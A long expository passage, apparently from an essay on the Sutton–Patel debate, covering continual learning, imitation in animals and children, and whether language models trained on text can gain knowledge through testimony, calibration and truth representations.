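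The argument about compression is plausible, but the benchmark results so far give it little support. Notepads and playbooks also compress experience, and they mostly did worse than keeping the full record. Compressing experience into weights, as pretraining does, might work better, but a model encounters each kind of fact many times during pretraining, while the baker mentions the mill only once.

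Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The products that Pathways AI described in August 2026 fit Lambert's forecast better, because they had gained longer contexts and larger memory files but their weights still didn't change between conversations.

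### Oak Lab

Oak Lab, the Toronto company that Sutton and Javed founded in July 2026, wants its algorithms to learn in real time "without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express. This rules out mixing in old examples, the usual protection against forgetting. The lab's long-term goal, also reported in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

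The design behind the company, OaK, is a year older. In a 2025 talk, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises, Sutton proposed that every part of the agent should learn continually and that each weight should have its own learned step size. The agent would also keep creating abstractions in five stages, which a squirrel's attempts to rob a bird feeder can illustrate:

1. It constructs a *feature*, a property of situations that is worth noticing, such as being within reach of the feeder.
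2. It sets itself the *subtask* of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an *option*, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here the option might be climbing the pole until the feeder is in reach.
4. It learns a *model* of the option, which predicts where the squirrel will end up and what it will gain or lose on the way.
5. It *plans* with that model, treating the whole climb as a single step.

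The agent can then build new features from the ones that help it plan. In time, it could think about journeys as well as muscle movements, without anyone having to tell it which abstractions to use.

Much of this remains to be done. According to the blogger galtay's notes on the talk, Sutton thought some parts were finished and others would follow if researchers could solve continual deep learning. For at least one part, he had lots of ideas but no specific proposal. He told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the system has discovered for itself. Sutton's original claim was too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero learned a model and planned with it in board games and Atari.

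The company's first research post concerns step sizes. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that Sutton and Javed extended IDBD to neural networks and tested it on data that mixed predictable signals with noise. Standard training adjusted all the weights after each error and so learned much of the noise, while the new method, NetworkIDBD, learned the real pattern. An agent that learns from single events needs to tell signal from noise, because one late delivery might mean that the mill is often late or just that there was a flat tyre. But the test is far from showing that a large network can keep learning this way for years without losing what it knew.

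The energy target is further off. Javed concedes that storing a trillion weights in today's memory chips would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. Sutton's estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would improve it about a hundredfold in ten years, so the same agent would have to run on 2,000 watts now. Javed believes the right algorithms could already use less power than that, but he expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first. He thinks this is why large companies with products to sell won't try them.

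## Do animals and children learn by imitation?

When Patel said that children start out by imitating people, Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He said that infants wave their hands, move their eyes and make noises without anyone showing them how. An infant may want to make a sound it has heard, but it has no example of the movements that would produce it. Sutton said that animals in general have basic processes for learning to predict and for learning by trial and error, but "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He added that supervised learning, in which a learner receives the right output for each input, doesn't happen in nature. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called formal schooling an exception and pointed out that squirrels do without it.

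The claim that animals imitate and the claim that they learn by supervised learning need separate tests. An animal imitates when it does something because it has seen or heard another animal do it. That isn't enough for supervised learning, in which the learner is given the correct output, because watching someone whistle doesn't show you what to do with your tongue.

### Do newborns copy faces?

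In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old copied adults' facial gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments. An adult looked blankly at each infant for 90 seconds, then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips four times in 15 seconds, and gave the infant 20 seconds to respond. Six students watched videos of the infants without knowing which gesture each had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be copying them. The students tended to favour the gesture the adult had made.

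A newborn has never seen its own tongue. To copy someone sticking theirs out, it has to work out which of its own movements matches what it sees. Psychologists call this the *correspondence problem*. If newborns can copy the gesture, evolution must have built in a solution.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. At each age, an experimenter showed the infants four facial gestures, two hand gestures, three sounds and two moving objects, such as a spoon coming out of a tube. At one week and at nine weeks, the infants stuck out their tongues more often when shown a tongue than when shown an open mouth, the usual comparison in earlier studies, but they did so just as often when shown a happy face. Testing nine gestures and sounds at four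 ages gave 36 chances to find imitation. In 14 of these, infants made the matching gesture or sound significantly more often than for at least one of the other ten displays, but they never made it significantly more often than for all ten.

Meltzoff and twelve other researchers replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* that flaws in the study's design had biased its results, and that a new analysis of the same data showed infants copying tongue protrusion at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that analysis statistically liberal and post hoc. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* says that most of the studies that found no imitation had tested infants after their first week.

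*Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but effects varied greatly between studies. None of 13 differences in method explained the variation, but it was associated with the researchers' institution. Either some laboratories do something right that nobody has identified, or the effect comes from researchers' freedom to choose what they measure and report. Several of these researchers had also worked on the 2016 study.

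Sutton asked Patel, "What about the first six months?" This was a good question, because the evidence for imitation at that age is weak and mostly concerns one gesture. But even if imitation begins at around six to eight months, as Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest, children could still learn by imitation for most of childhood.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes explains the late start by arguing that people learn to imitate. When an infant opens its hand, it sees the hand open, and when it smiles, adults smile back. Mirrors, dancing and clapping games provide more of these pairings. Each pairing links the sight of a movement to the command that produces it, through the same kind of association that makes a dog expect food when it hears a bell. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes showed that training can change these links. Normally, watching someone's index finger move makes the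 muscles of your own index finger slightly easier to activate. After adults had practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, the sight made the little finger's muscles easier to activate instead.

This doesn't prove that the original links came from learning, but it fits Heyes's theory well. If she is right, then Sutton is also right that imitation isn't a *basic* process. But it could still be important. Heyes compares imitation to reading, which nobody is born able to do and which greatly changes what a person can learn.

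### Needless steps

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children aged three and four, and young chimpanzees, how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull the reward out. The first step was useless, because a barrier inside the box separated the hole from the reward. The chimpanzees copied both steps when the box was opaque and hid the barrier. When the box was transparent, they mostly skipped the useless step, but the children kept copying it.

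Psychologists call this *overimitation*, and it is hard to stop. Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) first praised children for pointing out silly steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing its lid. The children still copied useless steps on new puzzles, even when the experimenter had told them not to. Some researchers think children mistake these steps for necessary ones. Others think children see them as the proper way to do things, since preschoolers will object when a puppet leaves one out.

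Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli found that Bushman children in the Kalahari overimitated about as much as children in Brisbane. But Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found very little overimitation among children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, although Aka adults did overimitate. The tendency therefore seems to depend partly on upbringing, as Heyes would expect.

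### Seals and poisonous roots

Patel used an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich to explain why people might copy so faithfully. To live on seals in the Arctic, you have to find them, make the right equipment and prepare the meat safely. No one could reason all of this out alone, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders.

Henrich supports this with history. In north-west Greenland, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many older Inuit. The survivors were expert Arctic hunters with every reason to reinvent the kayak, but they lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows, and got it back only when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived some forty years later. Sir John Franklin's expedition is a weaker case. In the 1840s the ice trapped it near King William Island, where Inuit families had lived for generations, and every man died. The comparison isn't fair, since more than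 a hundred sailors arriving together needed far more food than an Inuit camp did.

Trial and error can also teach the wrong lesson. Another of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes most of the bitter taste, so a cook who dropped the other steps would notice nothing wrong, and the poisoning might take years to show. A child who copies every step, even the ones that seem pointless, is safer than one who experiments.

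Sutton told Patel that he agreed with Henrich's account, but considered such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, prediction learning". Some of it does rest on trial and error. A boy who has watched a hundred seal hunts still has to throw the harpoon himself and see whether it hits. But the kayak and manioc examples suggest that what people learn by copying can determine whether they survive.

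### Bees and chimpanzees

In March 2024, two teams reported that animals had learned from each other what none of them had discovered alone, so the kind of learning in Henrich's examples may not be unique to people.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside and then a red one to reach sugar solution. Pushing the blue tab alone earned no reward. Three colonies had access to the boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. Bees can solve easier puzzles unaided, as Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) had found with a box that needed only one push.

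Training a bee to demonstrate how to open the box took about two days, and the researchers had to put extra sugar under the blue tab and gradually take it away. They then let each of 15 untrained bees forage with a demonstrator for 30 to 40 short sessions. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, though they had never received a reward for moving the blue tab.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when every attempt fails. A demonstrator can supply the missing success, but the observer needn't imitate it in any demanding sense. All five bees that succeeded had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, and none of the five whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately did. Observers also tended to walk close behind the demonstrator, which took them through much the same movements. Bridges and colleagues say that this reproduced the behaviour "without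 the need for imitative copying". Giurfa (2012), in *Social Learning in Insects*, had asked how much of insects' social learning goes beyond simple associations, and in this case it may be very little.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. The machine then released some peanuts. In three months, with about 75 balls lying around, no chimpanzee managed it. The machines stayed for another eight months, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

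The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months, 14 others learned the skill, all of them after watching at least nine successes. A chimpanzee called Rachel succeeded after nine observations, but another, Renate, never did despite 406.

The study leaves open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or only learned which objects mattered and where to use them. What chimpanzees learn from others is also limited. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports on four animals at the same sanctuary, which did not learn these skills from any of the six kinds of demonstration tried.

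Sutton could accept both 2024 results, because the observers learned for themselves and the demonstrators changed what they could learn from. But an account of animal learning that covers only an individual's own trials would have predicted that none of these animals would open the box.

### How a sparrow learns its song

Songbirds do imitate, in the ordinary sense of the word. A young male white-crowned sparrow listens to adult males before he can sing. Around 1970, Peter Marler found that a young bird would learn a song from a loudspeaker if he heard it between roughly his tenth and fiftieth days. The bird starts practising later, when he may no longer have a tutor to listen to. At first he makes quiet, variable sounds, rather like a baby's babbling. Over many weeks, they come to resemble the song he remembers.

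Experiments show that a male sparrow needs both a memory of adult song and practice to sing normally. A sparrow that grows up without hearing an adult sings abnormally however much he practises. In the 1960s Masakazu Konishi deafened sparrows that had heard adult song but had not yet begun to sing, and they also sang abnormally. A bird that can't hear himself can't compare his attempts with what he remembers.

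The practice looks much like reinforcement learning. One region of a young bird's brain adds random variation to the song, and when researchers temporarily silence that region, the song becomes much more uniform. In 2007 Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard had a computer measure the pitch of one syllable each time a Bengalese finch sang it, and play a burst of noise if the pitch was too low. The finches raised the syllable's pitch and avoided the noise.

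In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches. In many animals, such neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, much like the temporal-difference error. The researchers distorted what the finch heard of one syllable about half the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, a bird that has got used to this should expect 0.5. The errors would then be

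clean syllable: 1 − 0.5 = +0.5

distorted syllable: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

The neurons fired more when the finch sang the syllable cleanly and less when it didn't. Nobody had given the finch any food, so the firing reflected the finch's own judgment of its singing.

Sutton can point out that no tutor tells the bird which muscles to use. The bird finds the movements by trying them, and it checks the results itself, as his Verification Principle requires. He could add that most animals can't learn to sing this way. Chickens and monkeys, for example, develop most of their calls without having to copy them. So birdsong is a special adaptation, not one of the basic processes he had in mind.

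Birdsong also supports Patel's view in part, because a sparrow's standard of success comes from another bird. His song is correct when it matches what an older sparrow happened to sing, and a different tutor would have made a different song correct. Sutton told Patel that matching what others would say gives a language model no ground truth. But a young sparrow's ground truth is also a record of what another bird sang, and it is enough to give him a goal and a way to be wrong.

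### Movements and tokens

The bird and the language model are both trying to match a recording, but they get different help. Earlier formulas make the difference clear. In pretraining, the weights change in the direction

∇ log π(recorded token)

A simple model of the bird's practice would be

(score of this attempt − expected score) × ∇ log π(movement the bird made)

The first expression contains the right answer, while the second contains only what the bird did and how well it turned out. Suppose the bird remembers a note at 700 hertz and usually sings it at 600. If an attempt comes out at 610, it is closer than usual, so the movement that produced it becomes more likely. If an attempt comes out at 590, the movement becomes less likely. The bird needs many such steps to reach 700, whereas a language model in its place would receive the correct setting for every muscle.

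| Learner | What it observes | What it must find for itself | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee | Another bee opening the box | How to move the tabs | Reaching the sugar |
| Young sparrow | An adult's song | How to make those sounds | Matching the remembered song |
| Child | An adult using a tool | How to move its own hands | Getting the prize, or doing it properly |
| Language model in pretraining | The text so far, then the recorded token | Nothing more, since that token is the output | Giving the recorded token a high probability |

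In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn in the way the last row describes. He writes that animals watch demonstrations but never "teleoperate" one another. The closest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide a spoon, and that is rare. Teacher forcing does something similar to a language model at every token. Karpathy suggests that a fairer machine equivalent of human learning would be to show a model a problem and a person's solution, let it write its own solution, and reward it if the answer is right.

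Sutton's claim that supervised learning never occurs in nature is too strong. Many neuroscientists think the cerebellum, a part of the brain that fine-tunes movement, is a supervised learner. When you turn your head, your eyes turn the other way to keep the scene steady. If they turn too little, the image slips, and the brain uses the direction of the slip to correct the movement. But this correction comes from the animal's own senses, so it isn't a precedent for learning from human text.

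A learner that is shown the right output also misses what it would have learned by trying. By the time a sparrow can sing, it has tried thousands of movements and heard the sound each one makes, so it has learned about its own voice as well as the song. A language model can learn to write a persuasive letter in pretraining without having sent one and seen how the reader responds.

### Zebras, squirrels and ghosts

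Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about what animals start with. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of being born. It couldn't do this if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner would. He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and much of the rest is fine-tuning what evolution has already built.

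Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because AI developers can't rerun evolution but have the internet. He calls the result a ghost, an imperfect replica of the people who wrote the documents. Further training might make these ghosts more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still be extremely useful. He estimates a double-digit percent chance that he is wrong.

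In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, recorded later that month, Patel objected that evolution, unlike pretraining, supplies a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, because the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Rough arithmetic supports him. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of six billion bits. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, which leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each.

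Karpathy accepted that evolution must compress enormously. He replied that pretraining both fills a network with facts and builds the circuits that let it learn from its context. He would like to remove many of the facts, which he suspects hold networks back, and keep a "cognitive core". This view makes the comparison with evolution more reasonable, but in taking it Karpathy also concedes to Sutton that some of what networks take from human text may hinder them.

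In his follow-up to the Sutton interview, Patel instead compared evolution, which produced agents that learn from reward and can imitate when it suits them, with AI companies, which first built pure imitators and then trained them with rewards. The order matters because a child can choose whom to copy and whom to believe, but a network in pretraining has to copy everyone in its corpus.

Sutton answers all such arguments about human uniqueness by saying that people are animals, and that what they share with other animals is more interesting than what sets them apart. Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so anyone who wants to replicate human intelligence should study what makes humans special. Sutton considered the opposite obvious, and said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence".

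In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. This supports Sutton's view that people share much of their understanding of the physical world with other animals. But social learning seems to be more than a small addition, because it is where two-year-olds are already furthest ahead of other apes, and because technologies from kayaks to semiconductors depend on it.

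Patel conceded to Sutton that it is odd that all mammals keep learning throughout their lives and AI systems don't, yet AI systems can solve mathematics problems that no animal except humans could begin to understand. Sutton recognised this as Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for animals is often hard for machines, and vice versa.

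## When does learning from what others say give knowledge, and can a text predictor meet the conditions?

People learn by believing what others say as well as by copying what they do. Almost everything a person knows about history, distant countries and science came from someone who had seen it, worked it out or heard it from somebody else. Philosophers call this way of acquiring beliefs *testimony*. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony.

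Sutton objects that a language model learns only what people would say. But most human knowledge also depends on what people say, so we need to know what makes testimony a source of knowledge and whether a network that predicts text can meet the same conditions.

### Earned trust and default trust

Suppose a stranger tells you that Leeds won last night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two classical accounts of when you may believe her. On the account that goes back to Hume, you need positive reasons to think what she says is reliable, and those reasons can't rest on testimony. On the account that goes back to Thomas Reid, you may believe her unless you have a reason not to. Reid thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they are told, and that they have some sense of when a speaker isn't trustworthy.

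In 1992 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could establish that testimony is generally reliable without already relying on testimony. If you check what Alice says by asking Bill, and check Bill by asking Carly, you either come back to Alice eventually or never stop. Nobody has the time or equipment to confirm enough of history, medicine and biology by personal observation. If Hume's account requires people to establish the reliability of testimony independently, they know hardly anything from others.

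Some of Hume's followers reply that you only need reasons to trust this particular speaker on this particular subject. If a friend often tells you about his new pets, you can check what he says by going to see them. This requirement is much easier to meet, but it still seems to exclude a three-year-old, who has had little chance to check what her parents say. It is also hard for a traveller to meet when she asks a stranger the way to her hotel.

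Reid's account seems to have the opposite problem of permitting gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines that some aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the report, but you also have no idea whether aliens write diaries or novels, so it would be irrational to believe it. A network at the start of pretraining is in a similar position with every document, except that it gets billions of documents and can compare them.

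A network trained only on text can't meet Hume's condition, since any reason it had to trust a document would come from other documents. Coady's argument suggests that people don't fully meet it either. Reid's condition is easier to meet, but it applies to a hearer who believes what she is told. Pretraining rewards the network as much for predicting the next word of a lie or a novel as for predicting the next word of an honest report, so it doesn't favour believing what the text says.

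In another of Lackey's cases, Stella, a creationist teacher, has read the textbooks on evolution but rejects what they say. She still tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that her pupils come to know this, even though Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. If Lackey is right, people could gain knowledge from a language model whether or not the model believes anything. But Stella's lesson is a good source because it follows good textbooks, and a model's statements would need a similar connection to the facts. The case doesn't show that the model itself knows anything.

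In a case from Lackey, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Lackey denies that Quinn knows this, because Quinn would have believed it even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. On this view, a learner can gain knowledge from testimony only if it can respond to signs that a claim is false.

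### Whom children believe

Children start judging how reliable speakers are early. In *Trust in Testimony*, three- and four-year-olds heard one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. Both people then named objects that were new to the children. The children who could consistently tell which speaker was reliable preferred that speaker's names for the new objects.

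*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020) combines 88 experiments with children aged three to six, who generally trusted the more knowledgeable speaker. When that speaker had unpleasant characteristics and the less knowledgeable one was nice, older children still favoured the knowledgeable speaker, but three-year-olds did not. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that four- and five-year-olds preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one, but with age they increasingly chose a hesitant speaker who had been right before over a confident one who had been wrong.

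These children are doing roughly what Hume recommended, but younger ones can behave more as Reid described. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. She told some of them the wrong place, and others saw her put an arrow on it. At first they all looked there. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, while those she had told went on believing her.

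Children can check some claims with their own senses. Lane's *More than Meets the Eye* (2014) reviews research showing that preschoolers reject the claim that an object is a different colour from the one they see. But a child who always trusted her senses over other people would also reject the claims that germs exist and that the earth is round.

The test with familiar objects relies less on the senses than it seems to. A child who hears someone call a shoe a ball knows this is wrong only because other people taught her the word "shoe". Their teaching works well as a check because it came from people other than the speaker, though it isn't strictly the independent evidence that Hume's account requires. A network could judge a document in the same way, by how well it agrees with other documents.

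Agreement is much weaker evidence when everyone got the claim from the same source. According to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, it is unclear whether young children notice this. Next-token training does not adjust for shared sources, so sixty copies of one mistaken weather report count toward the loss sixty times.

### Colours learned from words

People blind from birth can't check what others tell them about colour, so John Locke thought they could never understand it. Kim (2019) describes his example of a blind person who learns to call marigolds yellow but thinks "yellow" refers to their texture.

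*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with practically all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

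The researchers then asked both groups to imagine an island with unfamiliar objects, such as green gems used for power. The groups made similar guesses about whether the next object of each kind would be the same colour, although no participant could have seen or read about these objects. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, told the National Eye Institute that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it.

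Hauptman, Keil and colleagues included a text-only version of GPT-4 in a related experiment, reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, which is colourful to appeal to children, and an instruction manual, which doesn't need to be. The table shows how closely the groups' answers agreed, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

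| Comparison | Number of colours | Difference between the objects in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The last figure is too low to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 nevertheless gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful, as both groups of people did. Hauptman and colleagues think blind people work out an object's appearance from what its makers wanted. They leave open whether GPT-4 does something similar or relies on its enormous memory for descriptions. GPT-4 is better than blind people at arbitrary facts, such as axolotls being pink.

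One blind participant explained that a manual would have a single colour to make it easy to find among other booklets, whereas GPT-4's explanation began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen a manual. A sighted person could truthfully have written this, so it is a good prediction of what someone would say, but it is false when GPT-4 says it. The estimate that GPT-4's explanation was meant to justify may still have been good.

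This research shows that a learner can come to know a lot about something it can't perceive, mostly from language. It doesn't show that language is enough on its own, because blind people can also touch, hear and ask questions. Their knowledge of appearances also has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

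### What is common and what is true

Pretraining can teach a network a common mistake because it rewards the network for matching its corpus. If 70 of 100 documents that mention bats' eyesight say that bats are blind, and the network has no other information, better training will bring its probability for "blind" closer to 0.7, even though no species of bat is blind.

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this problem with 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model they tried answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the misconceptions better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training after pretraining has since reduced such errors.

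Pretraining does provide some incentive to separate true claims from false ones, because they tend to come in different documents. Suppose careful writers wrote half of a corpus and get 10% of their claims wrong, while careless writers wrote the other half and get 60% wrong. The average claim then has a 35% chance of being false. If a document begins by saying that people use only a tenth of their brains, which is false, the odds that its writer is careless are

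0.6 : 0.1 = 6 : 1

The chance that the writer's next claim is false is therefore

6/7 × 60% + 1/7 × 10% ≈ 53%

If the first claim had been true, it would have been 25%. A network can use this pattern to better predict whether the document goes on to call bats blind, but only if it treats true and false claims differently.

In 2025 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small network on text where true statements appear together and false ones appear together. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later, its activations began to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

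This rewards a network for tracking what careful writers believe, but not for detecting a mistake that all of them share. In Silver's example of a society that thinks the earth is flat, the most careful writers might all say so, and the network would then group that claim with the true ones.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the claims she gives a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration about text, because its loss is a proper scoring rule. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions. On average, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. After further training, including on human preferences, the gap was 7.4 points.

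Exams are a favourable test because the answer printed after a question is usually correct, so a network that is calibrated about the printed answer will also be calibrated about the truth. If it were equally well calibrated in predicting what people write about bats, it would still give "blind" a probability of 0.7, even though bats can see.

Developers can also train a network to be calibrated about whether its answers are correct. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues had a network state its confidence, q, with each answer and used the reward

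reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. This training made the network much better calibrated without making it less accurate, whereas rewarding only correct answers made its calibration worse.

### Signals of truth inside the network

A network might often repeat a claim and still represent it as false. Researchers look for such representations by training probes on the activations that true and false sentences produce. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that linear probes trained on one subject, such as the locations of cities, often worked on others. They could also make a network treat false statements as true, or true statements as false, by changing its activations along the direction a probe had found.

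The tests included true denials that hardly anyone would write, such as "Lyon is not in Peru". True denials were on average less probable as text than false ones, so a probe that only measured how probable a sentence was would have done badly. Because the best probes still separated true statements from false ones, the networks must have represented something other than how common a statement was.

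But these signals don't always generalise. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier probes, trained on ordinary statements, failed when the researchers added "not" to the statements. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks have one direction that separates true from false in both positive and negative statements, and another that reverses when the statement is negative. A probe trained only on positive statements can confuse the two directions, but training it on both kinds of statement largely solves the problem.

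Other failures are harder to fix. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in models' own answers and found that the probes often didn't transfer between different kinds of task. In some cases, a model's activations indicated the right answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one. The evidence therefore fits several partly separate signals of correctness better than a single general one.

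In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described another signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model's internal activity favoured declining to answer a question about a person, but a familiar name suppressed this response. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unknown man, played chess. Similar errors can occur without interference. Andrej Karpathy's name was familiar, and when asked for one of his papers, the model gave a famous paper that he didn't write. The signal depended on whether the name was familiar, which isn't a reliable guide to whether the model can answer correctly.

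### Reliable and unreliable sources

To learn as selectively as the children did, a network would have to learn more from sources that had been right. In 2023 Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether this happens. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a language model on statements about who each alias referred to, along with questions and answers about those people. One tag marked statements that always fitted the answers, and another marked statements that never did.

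They then trained the network on statements about new aliases, some with each tag, but gave no answers. The network later did better on questions about the aliases that had come with the reliable tag. Nobody had told it what the tags meant, and the training loss was calculated the same way for both. This resembles the children's preference for new words from the speaker who had named familiar objects correctly.

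Real documents don't have such clear labels. In 2024 Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave language models conflicting web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. The models were influenced mainly by how relevant a page was to the question, and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Those features are imperfect evidence of accuracy, since a dishonest writer can add references too, but relevance alone is almost no evidence of it.

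In the first experiment, the network learned during training which tag fitted the other text. In the second, trained models had to judge unfamiliar pages in their input. So a network can learn to favour a reliable source without being good at recognising whether an unfamiliar one is reliable.

### Why language models make things up

Even a corpus with no false statements wouldn't prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these *hallucinations*.

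Kalai and colleagues explain them by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. Any language model can serve as a simple judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The researchers imagine testing this judge on a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones. They prove that

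share of false statements the model produces ≥ 2 × share the judge gets wrong − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration that should be small after pretraining.

Suppose a network knows that everyone has a birthday but has no information about anyone's date, so it gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones. Every statement falls just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all and gets half of the mixture wrong. δ is zero, and the formula gives

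2 × ½ − 1/364 ≈ 99.73%

The network picks the wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.73%. It is perfectly calibrated, since it gives each date the right probability, but it is almost always wrong when it names one. It could avoid mistakes by always writing "I don't know", but then it would be a poor model of a corpus full of birthdays.

A corpus gives some birthdays many times, some once and others never. The number of facts that appear once is a good guide to how many are missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained network to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Other errors have different causes. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it repeatedly answered "2" or "3", although the correct answer, one, can be found by counting the letters in the question.

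Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a mistake or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests to change their scoring. For example, if a wrong answer cost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would have an expected score of

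p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

and guessing would pay only when p was above 75%.

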